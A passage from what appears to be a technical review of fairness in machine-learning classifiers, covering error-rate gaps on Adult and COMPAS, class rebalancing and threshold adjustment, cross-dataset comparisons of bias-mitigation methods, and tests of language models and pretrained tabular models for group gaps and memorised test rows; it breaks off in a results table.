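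The paper gives strong evidence that individual predictions vary, but the small gaps it reports need checking. It defines error rates in the usual way, yet reports false negative rates on Adult of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, while Chen and colleagues found 44.8% and 38.8% with the same kind of model. Dividing the paper's rates by the base rates of 11.4% and 31.3% gives 46% and 37%, close to Chen and colleagues' figures. The reported rates therefore seem to be shares of everyone in the group rather than of those with a positive label. If so, the gap on Adult is reversed, and the model misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

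Applying the same conversion to COMPAS, with the base rates in ProPublica's published table, raises the false positive rate from 12.6% to about 21% for white defendants and from 14.7% to about 28% for others. The gap grows from about 2 points to about 7. This is still much smaller than the 21 points ProPublica measured, but ProPublica was testing Northpointe's tool and compared white defendants with Black defendants only.

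Withholding predictions also removes people from the comparison. With random forests on COMPAS, the 0.75 limit would exclude almost half of the test set. On Adult, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people excluded, compared with 17% overall. The measured gap no longer covers these people, but a court or bank would still have to decide about them in some other way.

### Resampling, reweighting and moving the threshold

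The usual remedies for class imbalance change the training data. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) describes the main ones. Undersampling deletes cases with the common label, and random oversampling duplicates cases with the rare one. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial cases between a real case and a similar neighbour. Reweighing gives each combination of group and label its own weight without changing the rows.

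Resampling methods all have limits on small groups. Balancing MIMIC by undersampling would delete about 85% of the survivors, which tends to increase variance. Oversampling duplicates records without adding new people, so the data would still include only 19 American Indian students who never passed the bar. SMOTE can create cases that make no sense, such as someone who is 40% in one occupation and 60% in another.

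Dablain and colleagues argue that training data should be balanced by label and group together, and report that this reduced gaps in error rates. But error rates do not measure calibration. If positive cases count w times as much as negative ones in training, and the model fits well, everyone's predicted odds of a positive label are w times their true odds. The table shows the effect on a man and a woman in Adult who each have a 20% chance of earning more than $50,000, assuming the model's inputs reveal their sex, directly or through proxies.

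| Training data | Woman's score | Man's score | Real chance at which the score reaches 0.5: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50%, 50% |
| Labels balanced overall | 0.43 | 0.43 | 25%, 25% |
| Reweighing to make the label independent of sex | 0.39 | 0.15 | 28%, 58% |
| Labels balanced within each sex | 0.66 | 0.35 | 11%, 31% |

Balancing the labels overall makes every score too high, but the same rule applies to both sexes, so anyone who knows w can reverse it. The last two methods give different scores to men and women with the same chance of a positive label, so the scores are no longer calibrated across groups. These methods can still narrow the demographic parity gap, because they make positive predictions easier to get for women than for men.

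The last column also shows that, for a well-fitted model, rebalancing the training data has the same effect on predictions as moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 on the original scores would flag the same people as balancing the labels overall, without damaging calibration. This holds only approximately for real models, because reweighting can also change which patterns a simple model learns.

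Moving a shared threshold also changes the gap. Suppose the scores of people with positive labels follow a bell curve in both groups, and group B's curve is half a standard deviation lower. A strict threshold that identifies 2.3% of positive cases in group A identifies 0.6% in group B, a gap of under 2 points. If the threshold is lowered to identify 60% of positive cases in group A, the gap is about 20 points, and at 98% it is about 4. The model ranks people the same way at all three thresholds. On a dataset like MIMIC, where a threshold of 0.5 misses most deaths, an equal opportunity gap measured only at 0.5 may therefore be a poor guide to the gap at the threshold a hospital would use.

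Any class balancing should be limited to the training data. Suppose a mortality model identifies 25.5% of deaths and wrongly flags 2% of survivors. At MIMIC's death rate of 13.2%, about 66% of its positive predictions are correct. On a test set of half deaths and half survivors, the figure would be 93%, even though the model's error rates are the same.

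## Comparing bias-mitigation methods across datasets

Papers that propose a mitigation method usually report that it closes a gap between groups with less loss of accuracy than earlier methods. In large comparisons, no method performs best on every dataset. The result that has held up best across datasets favours adjusting thresholds after training, which is one of the oldest and simplest methods.

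### Three places to intervene

Researchers divide bias-mitigation methods into pre-processing, which changes the training data; in-processing, which changes the training procedure; and post-processing, which changes the trained model's predictions. Pre-processing in this sense does not include routine data preparation.

*Reweighing*, from the previous section, acts on the data. A person in group a with label y gets the weight

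w(a, y) = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | A = a).

In Adult, 24.8% of people earn more than $50,000, but only 11.4% of women do, so a high-earning woman gets a weight of 0.248/0.114, or 2.18. High-earning men get 0.79, low-earning women 0.85 and low-earning men 1.09. In the weighted data, 24.8% of each sex are high earners, so the model trains on data in which income and sex are unrelated.

*Representation learning* also changes the data, but it does so by replacing the features. A neural network turns each record into a new set of numbers, and training minimises (1 − γ) × prediction loss + γ × fairness loss. The fairness loss measures how much information the new numbers contain about the sensitive attribute, and a higher γ gives it more weight. If this worked perfectly, a trusted body could pass the new records to outside analysts, who could train any model on them but could not infer anyone's race.

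In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) question how well fair representation learning removes information about a sensitive attribute. They prove that a network removes none of this information if every layer turns different inputs into different outputs, though it may make the information harder to find. They then tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searches for a model that can recover the attribute. They conclude that methods without random noise or rounding have serious problems removing the information, even when their output seems fair at first.

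The *reductions approach* acts during training. It turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with unequal costs. For demographic parity between men and women in Adult, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure the gap.
2. Add a charge for each positive prediction for a man and a discount for each one for a woman.
3. Retrain with these costs, measure the gap again, and raise or lower the charge.
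4. After many rounds, combine the trained models by choosing one at random for each prediction, with probabilities that keep the average gap within the limit.

A simpler version, grid search, tries a fixed list of charges and keeps the best single model.

If a model estimates probabilities well and its inputs include sex, these penalties have the same effect as a separate threshold for each sex. Suppose training minimises the error rate plus λ times the demographic parity gap. For a man with probability p of a high income, the expected loss is 1 − p + λ/P(man) for a positive prediction and p for a negative one. The positive prediction has the lower loss only if p is above 0.5 + λ/(2P(man)). For a woman, the threshold is 0.5 − λ/(2P(woman)). About 67% of the people in Adult are men, so a λ of 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women.

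Group-specific thresholds can meet a fairness criterion without retraining the model. For demographic parity, the evaluator looks for the pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same share of positive predictions with the fewest errors. Equalized odds is harder because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups. Moving a group's threshold changes both of its rates along a curve, and the two groups' curves may not meet at a useful point.

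The method then needs some randomness. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, the model identifies 60% of positive cases in group A and 70% in group B. To bring group B down to 60%, the method could keep the model's prediction for 83.3% of its members, predict negative for another 15% whatever their scores, and predict positive for the last 1.7%. This equalizes the rates only by making predictions for group B worse. Allowing a small gap between the groups can make the randomness unnecessary.

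Group-specific thresholds require the sensitive attribute at decision time, when it may be unavailable or illegal to use. Reweighing and the reductions approach need it only during training.

### What earlier comparisons found

In 2019, Friedler and colleagues published an early comparison of mitigation methods on five datasets. Later researchers cite it as evidence that small choices in preparing and splitting the data affect the results.

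*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 methods (17 counting variants) on five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases, and results depended on the task, the type of model, the sensitive attribute and the measures used.

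In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) tested methods that reduce bias during training, running 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, some of them image datasets. HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, gave the best trade-off overall. Few earlier papers had used it as a baseline. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to infer the attribute from the predictions, gave erratic results.

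They also found that the accuracy earlier papers reported on Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points, far more than the accuracy lost with most mitigation methods. Data preparation can also differ widely. The benchmark's version of COMPAS has 405 features, while *Where to Intervene?* uses seven.

Before testing any mitigation, Han and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network ten times on each dataset, with different splits and random seeds. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation for some of the datasets.

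| Dataset and groups | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| ACSMobility, race | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

A 3-point cut in the demographic parity gap would be detectable after one run on Adult, but on COMPAS a different random split could produce the same change. ACSMobility has no gap to reduce, so every method will look useless or harmful on it. Han and colleagues recommend Adult and COMPAS for testing fairness methods and advise against Bank Marketing and German Credit. Their advice concerns only whether a gap appears reliably and does not address the flaws in the COMPAS label.

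### FairGround: seven methods on 44 datasets

*Bias Begins with Data* reports a much broader test on the 44 datasets in the FairGround collection. The researchers combined these with the available sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios, such as COMPAS with age. They ran seven mitigation methods and an unmitigated logistic regression on each scenario with five random splits, producing 5,440 models. Two of the methods act on the data, four during training and one on the predictions. The researchers reduced every sensitive attribute to two values.

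They measured how much each method changed four scores compared with the unmitigated model: balanced accuracy, F1 score (which combines positive predictive value and true positive rate), demographic parity and equalized odds. The formula for equalized odds in the paper's appendix uses only true positive rates, so it is an equal opportunity gap.

Many of the changes were no larger than 0.01, and the researchers describe the methods as ineffective in these cases. That is true of some, but on datasets such as ACSMobility, an ordinary model may have a gap below 0.01 to begin with. Counting only scenarios with a substantial initial gap would better show how often the methods fail.

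The methods' rankings varied considerably between scenarios, even for representation learning, grid search and adversarial debiasing, which tended to do well. Representation learning sometimes failed to produce a usable model. When methods noticeably improved fairness, predictive performance often fell.

To find out why results varied, the researchers trained a random forest for each method to predict its effect from a dataset's characteristics. For equalized odds, the most important characteristic on average was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute, although the proportions of binary and integer columns mattered more for adversarial debiasing. The difference in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. These importance scores don't show whether strong proxies help or hurt a method, and they don't establish a cause. They are still a reason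 to expect different results on Adult and COMPAS, because sex is much easier to infer in Adult than race is in COMPAS.

The paper does not give separate results for COMPAS, Adult or the law school data, but two of its tables give some indication of how they compare with the other datasets. One shows that each of the seven methods had the smallest equalized odds gap on at least one of the 44 datasets. On the three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the methods never came first on either fairness measure. A researcher who used only these datasets could wrongly dismiss those methods, although with only three datasets, each method also has few chances to come first.

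The other table lists 22 scenarios chosen so that methods rank differently on each. An algorithm selected them by repeatedly adding the scenario whose results correlated least with those already included. The collection includes all three versions of COMPAS and one version of the law school data, but not Adult. The COMPAS versions use age, or age and sex, as the sensitive attribute, and the law school version uses sex, so the collection provides little evidence about how methods rank on either dataset when the groups are racial.

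Low correlation can also come from noise. The collection's second entry is a heart disease dataset with only 303 patients, so a test set might contain fewer than 100. The methods' ranking on such a small dataset could be largely random, and the algorithm would still count the resulting low correlation as diversity.

### Seven ways to prepare one dataset

Even a single dataset can produce conflicting rankings. Simson and colleagues showed this with Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened a term deposit after a sales call. Nine papers in their survey used the dataset, with seven different ways of preparing it. The differences were in which of two versions of the file was used, whether the sensitive attribute was age, job or marital status, and how age was split into two groups.

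Simson and colleagues trained 13 models without mitigation on each of the seven versions and averaged the results over ten random splits. They ranked the models within each version and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on two versions, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1 score, so researchers using different versions would choose similar models by that measure. For equalized odds, the average correlation was 0.04, and in one case the second-fairest model in one version was the second least fair in another. As in FairGround, the printed formula for equalized odds covers only true positive rates. Rankings by demographic parity, which has less sampling error, were more stable.

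The figure of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of preparation alone. Some of the seven versions use different sensitive attributes, and the model that is fairest by age need not also be fairest by marital status. Chance also affects the rankings, because in the version of Bank Marketing that Han and colleagues used, the smaller age group is under 3% of customers and only about 12% of all customers have a positive label. Comparing rankings from two sets of splits of the same version would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

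Simson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the algorithms from Friedler and colleagues' 2019 comparison, most of which are fairness-aware. This time they measured accuracy and the ratio of selection rates. The fairness rankings were again unstable, so this instability also affects comparisons of mitigation methods.

### Thresholds compared on equal terms

Researchers who propose new mitigation methods have often reported that their methods beat group-specific thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt argue that many of these comparisons were unfair to thresholds, for two reasons. First, researchers usually set thresholds to remove the gap between groups completely, while the new method leaves some of it. The following invented results illustrate the problem.

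| | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 82.0% | 20 |
| New method | 80.0% | 5 |
| Thresholds, no gap allowed | 78.5% | 0 |
| Thresholds, gap of up to 5 allowed | 80.5% | 5 |

At the same gap, thresholds are half a point more accurate than the new method, but a paper that reported only the first three rows could present the new method as 1.5 points more accurate. Common software packages could not set thresholds for a chosen gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote code that can. It chooses each group's true and false positive rates with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

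The second reason is that the new method may start from a better model. If a researcher applies a new method to a neural network and thresholds to a logistic regression, the whole difference in results may come from the neural network. Cruz and Hardt address this by "unprocessing" a model trained with a fairness method, which means giving each group the threshold that maximises accuracy. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness constraint, and they can then apply fair thresholds to the same scores.

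They tested this on the five folktables tasks and on a survey of medical spending, and left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their flaws. For each census task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They unprocessed all of them and picked the most accurate one on a validation set, without looking at fairness. They then varied the permitted gap in steps of one percentage point and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set.

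With thresholds applied, that one model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness on all six datasets, within the 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient, the full version of the reductions approach, took about ten times as long to train as the same type of model without it.

On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such methods help only by producing better scores, and that thresholds are still the best way to turn those scores into fair decisions.

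An existing theorem supports the result by showing that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to satisfy equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed counterexamples, but none appeared in these datasets.

The finding is compatible with FairGround's unstable rankings. FairGround trained one model per method on each split and used logistic regression for the methods that need a separate model. It ranked the results on each measure separately, so a method can rank first for fairness by giving up more accuracy than the others. FairGround also may not have tested ordinary group-specific thresholds. Its text describes them, but a results table labels the method as calibrated equalized odds, which changes some predictions at random.

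Thresholds may not do as well on small datasets. The smallest dataset in Cruz and Hardt's study has 49,000 rows. A 20% validation set from COMPAS would have about 1,200 people, and thresholds that equalise error rates among them may not do so among others. *Where to Intervene?*, which includes Adult and COMPAS, offers some indirect evidence. On its privacy-protected synthetic data, methods that adjust predictions tended to give the most stable trade-offs. Reweighing also reduced gaps reliably but often lowered predictive performance more.

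### Why closing one gap opens another

Even the best method for equalized odds can make another measure worse. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation in January 2026 that limits what any method can achieve. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. With A = 1 for one group and A = 0 for the other, the equation is

δ_B + δ_C = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)].

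δ_B is the difference in average score between groups among people with the same label. δ_C is the difference in actual outcomes between groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages that count most where there are many people from both groups. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and label. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

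The proof splits the covariance between label and group, which measures how strongly the two are associated, into two parts. The first, δ_C, is the covariance that remains among people with the same score. For a calibrated score, the second equals the covariance between score and group, which the proof splits again. One part of this, δ_B, is the covariance that remains among people with the same label. The other part depends on the difference between the average scores of people with positive and negative labels, and the mean squared error determines this difference.

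The equation also works for yes-or-no predictions if each person's score is the actual outcome rate among people with the same prediction. One example is the two groups of 1,000 from the first section, where closing the demographic parity gap meant adding 200 false positives in group B.

| | Original predictions | After closing the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 20 | 0 |
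| Mean squared error | 0.180 | 0.214 |
| Total unfairness budget | 0.0375 | 0.0447 |
| Part from unequal predictive values (δ_C) | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| Part from unequal error rates (δ_B) | 0.0125 | −0.0053 |

The change doubled the part that comes from predictive values. The error-rate part became negative because group B now has the higher false positive rate. The total also grew because the predictions became less accurate.

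Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. As they gave models more features, error and total unfairness fell together, close to the predicted line. This confirms that the estimates work on real samples, but the equation had to hold because it is a mathematical identity.

The more informative experiment applied reweighing, exponentiated gradient and several methods that adjust predictions. Methods that reduced either δ_B or δ_C tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. The researchers then trained logistic regressions with a penalty on score differences among people with positive labels. On some datasets, this also reduced the differences among people with negative labels. On COMPAS, it reversed the negative-label difference, which then favoured the other group.

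The equation also helps explain why datasets differ. The mean squared error of a calibrated score can't exceed p(1 − p), the error from giving everyone the overall base rate p. This puts an upper limit on each dataset's budget. The next table shows these limits, calculated from the base rates in earlier sections. The MIMIC row assumes that 55% of patients are men.

| Dataset and groups | Difference in a group's share between the two labels (points) | p(1 − p) | Largest possible budget |
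|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men | 23.5 | 0.187 | 0.044 |
| COMPAS, Black and white, as published | 11.6 | 0.249 | 0.029 |
| Law school, Black and white, passed eventually | 27.1 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| MIMIC, women and men | 1.1 | 0.115 | 0.001 |

The limit for Adult is about 35 times the limit for MIMIC, so a method tested on MIMIC by sex has very little net unfairness to remove or shift. The law school limit is low because few students fail, even though in this comparison Black students make up 32% of those who fail and 5% of those who pass.

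Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so the budget can be small even when individual gaps are large. Reducing a particular gap can still be worthwhile. For example, a court may reasonably accept less equal predictive values in return for more equal false positive rates. Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, but this applies to the weighted total. Closing the one gap that matters in a given case can still reduce accuracy.

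### What a general comparison would need

To show that one method is generally better than another, a study must compare them on several datasets, at the same remaining gap between groups. The baselines should include adjusting the decision thresholds of the most accurate available model. Cruz and Hardt's study meets these conditions for equalized odds on large surveys, but nobody has done the same for small court or hospital datasets.

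Fixed splits, which FairGround's software provides, would remove one source of disagreement because every method would be trained and tested on the same people. A single fixed split would make results repeatable but not necessarily representative, so a comparison should use several and report how much the results vary.

Researchers also need to document their preprocessing. Simson and colleagues could not determine the label in 16% of the 262 prediction experiments they examined, or the sensitive attribute in 9%. In half of these experiments, they either had to guess which features the researchers had used or could not tell. Source code was available for only 39% of all 280 experiments in their survey.

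Testing a method on varied datasets would show where it stops working, but adding datasets doesn't always add variety. FairGround's 44 datasets include five full-size versions of folktables tasks and five smaller versions of the same tasks. Its most geographically diverse collection, with no two datasets from the same country, has only ten datasets.

The simulations that Bao and colleagues ask for would add tests against known true outcomes. *Where to Intervene?* uses a generator that can add historical bias, measurement errors or unequal group sizes in known amounts. The researchers adjusted its settings until the fairness measures indicated strong bias. This ensures that there is bias to reduce but gives little indication of how often such conditions occur. A simulation based on measured error rates, such as the differences in arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found, would be a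 more realistic test.

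## Language models and pretrained tabular models on the same datasets

The classifiers in the previous sections learned only from the training rows of each dataset. Researchers now also test language models, which are pretrained on vast amounts of text, and tabular models pretrained on many other tables. Both kinds can make predictions on Adult or COMPAS without further training. Any gap between groups can come from the pretraining as well as from the dataset.

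### From a table row to a prompt

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, convert each row of a dataset into a text prompt. One row of Adult describes a 24-year-old woman who has never married, has some college education and works 40 hours a week in sales for a private employer. The prompt first tells the model to predict whether income exceeds $50,000 and to answer either "greater than 50K" or "less than or equal to 50K". It then lists ten features, one per line, each as a name and a value ("age: 24"), and ends with "Answer:". The language model continues the text, and a program converts its answer into a positive or negative prediction.

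A zero-shot prompt includes no labelled rows, while a few-shot prompt includes some in the same format as the row to be classified. Neither changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning continues training on the dataset. The model outputs a phrase rather than a score, so an evaluator can't calculate AUROC, check calibration or adjust the threshold for each group unless the provider also reveals the probability of each answer.

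### How a pretrained tabular model differs

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* describes the design of pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, which take the table as numbers. The evaluator supplies labelled rows as context, together with the rows to predict. The network turns the entries into lists of numbers, repeatedly updates them by comparing entries across rows and across columns, and then outputs a score for each unlabelled row. It does this in one pass, without changing its weights.

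The network can do this because its developers trained it to predict hidden labels in many tables, and it learned a general way of inferring labels from similar rows. It does not use column names, so it uses only the values in a column called "sex". A language model, by contrast, has learned associations with words such as "female" and "sales" from its training text.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The table shows the equal opportunity gaps they reported for Adult and COMPAS.

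| | Adult: gap by sex (points) | Adult: accuracy for women, men | COMPAS: gap by race (points) | COMPAS: accuracy for Black defendants, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 48.3 | 90%, 74% | 33.4 | 66%, 66% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 27.1 | 90%, 78% | 21.4 | 63%, 64% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with flipped labels | 3.7 | 68%, 61% | 7.7 | 48%, 41% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 7.1 | 92%, 80% | 14.8 | 61%, 62% |
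| Small neural network | 12.3 | 92%, 82% | 20.1 | 67%, 66% |

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 identified 84% of high-earning men and 36% of high-earning women in the Adult dataset. On COMPAS, the positive label appears, from the selection rates, to mean that a defendant was not rearrested. If rearrest is the positive label instead, as is more common, the model's false positive rate was 44% for Black defendants and 11% for other defendants. Some of that gap may come from Northpointe's tool, because the prompt included its rating of each defendant as low, medium or high risk.

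Removing the sensitive attribute from the prompt cut the gap to 27.3 points on Adult and 15.7 on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned social biases from its training text. The model could still infer sex from the relationship column in the Adult prompt, so the remaining gap on Adult does not show how it would treat people whose sex it could not infer.

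They also interpret the flipped-label results as evidence of inherent bias, arguing that if examples with the wrong labels cancel a gap, the gap must have come from associations the model already had. But the accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation. Predictions that carry little information about the label tend to have small gaps, whatever the model learned earlier. With flipped labels, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss on COMPAS. On Adult, it was less accurate for both sexes than always predicting low income, which would produce no gap.

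German Credit shows the same problem without flipped labels. GPT-3.5 rated about 98% of applicants as good risks, so its gaps between men and women were close to zero and its accuracy was about 50%.

### A larger comparison in 2026

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight mitigation methods for ordinary classifiers with eight for language models on Adult, COMPAS and a table of 30,000 credit card customers, labelled by whether they defaulted. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, with 16 examples in each few-shot prompt. Results are averages over three random splits. The next table shows equal opportunity gaps before any mitigation, with accuracy in brackets. The first column averages four types of classifier.

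| Dataset and groups | Ordinary classifiers | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, 16 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 9.6 (85%) | 17.9 (77%) | 7.9 (78%) |
| Adult, race | 7.7 (85%) | 16.1 (77%) | 7.6 (79%) |
| COMPAS, sex | 22.1 (65%) | 14.9 (64%) | 19.6 (59%) |
| COMPAS, race | 23.6 (65%) | 77.8 (64%) | 52.4 (63%) |
| Credit, sex | 1.1 (81%) | 19.4 (78%) | 2.8 (64%) |
| Credit, age | 3.0 (81%) | 2.3 (78%) | 8.7 (67%) |

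The results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on the two comparisons they share, Adult by sex and COMPAS by race. In both, the language model without examples had a larger gap than ordinary classifiers, and examples reduced it. The pattern reversed on COMPAS by sex and credit by age, where GPT-4o-mini had the smaller gap without examples and adding them made it larger.

Li and colleagues report that the equal opportunity gap, averaged over all mitigation methods, was 59.6% smaller for ordinary classifiers than for GPT-4o-mini. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's total gap comes from the COMPAS task that compares racial groups. Without that task, the classifiers' gap would be about 35% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's.

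The researchers repeated the Adult tests with four stronger models. Without examples, the gap between men and women was 14.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.9 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 31.6 for GPT-5 and 49.2 for DeepSeek-v3.2. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (83% against 77%) but had a much larger gap. These results give no reason to assume the gap shrinks as models improve, though newer models have since replaced the four stronger models tested.

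Flipped labels worked less well than in the 2023 study. On Adult by sex, the gap was 15.5 points, twice the gap with ordinary examples. On COMPAS by race, flipping halved the gap to 25.3 points, but accuracy fell to 44%, again below chance. The two studies used different models and different numbers of examples, either of which could explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues also describe flipping only selected labels, such as changing an unfavourable label to a favourable one for someone in the disadvantaged group.

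Earlier papers on mitigation with language models reported better results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the papers' use of test sets with equal numbers of people from each combination of group and label. They compared balanced test sets of 512 people from Adult with random samples of the same size. On the random samples, the mitigation methods' demographic parity gap was more than twice as large and their equal opportunity gap was about 50% larger.

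Only the first of these changes results directly from balancing, which removes the difference in base rates. The equal opportunity gap does not depend on base rates, so balancing should not change it on average. The gap by sex barely moved, from 9.3 points in balanced sets to 8.9 in random ones, with the unmitigated model included. The gap by race rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but sampling error could account for most of that increase, because a random sample of 512 contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, compared with 128 in a balanced set. Balanced testing also can't explain the Adult results of Liu and colleagues, because their figures imply a test set in which about 13% of women and 30% of men were high earners.

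Fine-tuning made the language models more competitive, but its effect on fairness gaps was inconsistent. On COMPAS, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 67.5% and an equal opportunity gap by race of 61.8 points, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B had 64.5% and 11.7 points. Correlation tuning, which adjusts the training data before fine-tuning, cut GPT-4o-mini's gap to 5.1 points. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that resampling the data did not reliably help GPT-3.5. For Li and colleagues, fine-tuning took an average of 1.1 hours and cost an average of $8.32 for each task and method.

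With weaker models, adding examples can create a gap between groups. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), models without examples performed at chance on Adult and had negligible racial gaps, and adding examples raised both accuracy and the gaps. On COMPAS, the models predicted the same label for everyone, so their fairness figures are uninformative.

### Whether the models have already seen the rows

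Adult has been public since 1996 and ProPublica's COMPAS files since 2016. A language model's training text may therefore include the rows and labels used to test it, a problem known as contamination.

Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish three things a model might have taken from a table. Knowledge covers facts about the dataset, such as its column names. Learning means picking up the statistical patterns in the data. Memorisation means reproducing particular rows, which nobody could do from the patterns alone. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed that work and tested for memorisation in four ways:

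- Header test: give the model the first few rows of the file and ask for the next ones.
- Row completion: give it consecutive rows from a random place and ask for the next row.
- Feature completion: give it a row with one nearly unique value missing and ask for that value.
- First token: give it consecutive rows and ask only for the first piece of text in the next one.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of Adult exactly, but completed none of 250 random rows and none of 250 survey weights. Programming tutorials often display the first rows of a popular table, which is probably why the models reproduced only those. On the Titanic passenger list, GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 random rows. The researchers built ACSIncome from 2022 census data and found no sign that either model had memorised it. They did not test COMPAS, the law school data or MIMIC.

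They then measured how memorisation affects accuracy by slightly changing digits and identifiers in the data, which should not matter to a model that relies on general patterns. GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic fell from 96% to 82%. On Adult it stayed at 81%, which fits the finding that the model had not memorised random rows. But replacing Adult's column names and categories with uninformative codes and rescaling its numbers cut accuracy to 63%. GPT-4 was relying on what the words mean, and its associations with those words could produce a gap between men and women even without any memorised rows.

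Newer checks are less reassuring. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) repeated the memorisation tests on several newer models and again found 0 of 250 on Adult. But its own framework found signs of contamination, and the paper calls exact recall an unreliable proxy. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32b identified Adult by name and described its uses, though it could not reproduce the exact list of columns. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that tested language models on public tables and found that none had checked for contamination.

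### What memorisation would do to a gap

These checks concern recall and accuracy, but recalling test labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model recalls the correct label for a share m of the test rows in every group and predicts the rest as usual. If its usual true positive rate is T, its measured rate becomes m + (1 − m)T, and the equal opportunity gap shrinks to 1 − m times its real size. A model that recalled half the rows would show a 24-point gap on the test set when its gap on new people would be 48 points.

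Uneven recall can create a gap instead. If the usual true positive rate is 60% for both sexes, but the model recalls the labels for half of the men and a quarter of the women, the measured rates are 80% and 70%. Li and colleagues argue that leakage would more likely favour language models than hurt them, so it can't explain why these models did worse. The argument is good for accuracy but weaker for gaps, because uneven recall can raise the rates for both sexes and still create a gap between them.

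MIMIC differs because its licence forbids sharing the records, which should keep them off the public web. The closest parallel in the tests by Bordt and colleagues is a credit dataset from the company FICO, which people can download only after signing an agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 listed its column names but showed no sign of having memorised its rows. They did not produce the column names of a pneumonia dataset that had never been released. A language model may still have learned about MIMIC from the many papers that describe it, and someone could have posted records in breach of the licence. The licence also makes it harder to test online models for memorised records.

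### A fair model trained only on synthetic tables

Pretraining on artificial tables avoids the problem of memorised rows. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, from August 2026, uses this approach for a model called FairTFM, which learned from 300,000 generated tables, each with 150 rows and six features. For each table, the training procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random, treat it as the sensitive attribute and divide it into groups.
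2. Split the rows into a labelled context and a set of rows to predict.
3. Train one output to predict the hidden labels and another to predict the hidden sensitive attribute.
4. Reverse the training signal from the second output before it reaches the shared network, so that the network learns to discard information about the attribute.

A weight, λ, sets the strength of the reversed signal. To use the model, an evaluator marks a column such as sex as the sensitive attribute in the context rows, but does not have to supply that column for the people whose labels the model predicts.

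The researchers tested it on 120 census tasks from folktables and 12 tasks from other sources. The 12 include Adult with three sensitive attributes, the law school data with two, and COMPAS with race. The rest come from German Credit, diabetes records and labelled photographs of celebrities. Adult is also census data, so the 12 are not entirely separate from the folktables tasks. The table gives averages over the 12.

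| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no mitigation | 79.3% | 0.828 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Logistic regression, no mitigation | 78.4% | 0.803 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Boosted trees with exponentiated gradient | 77.7% | 0.695 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
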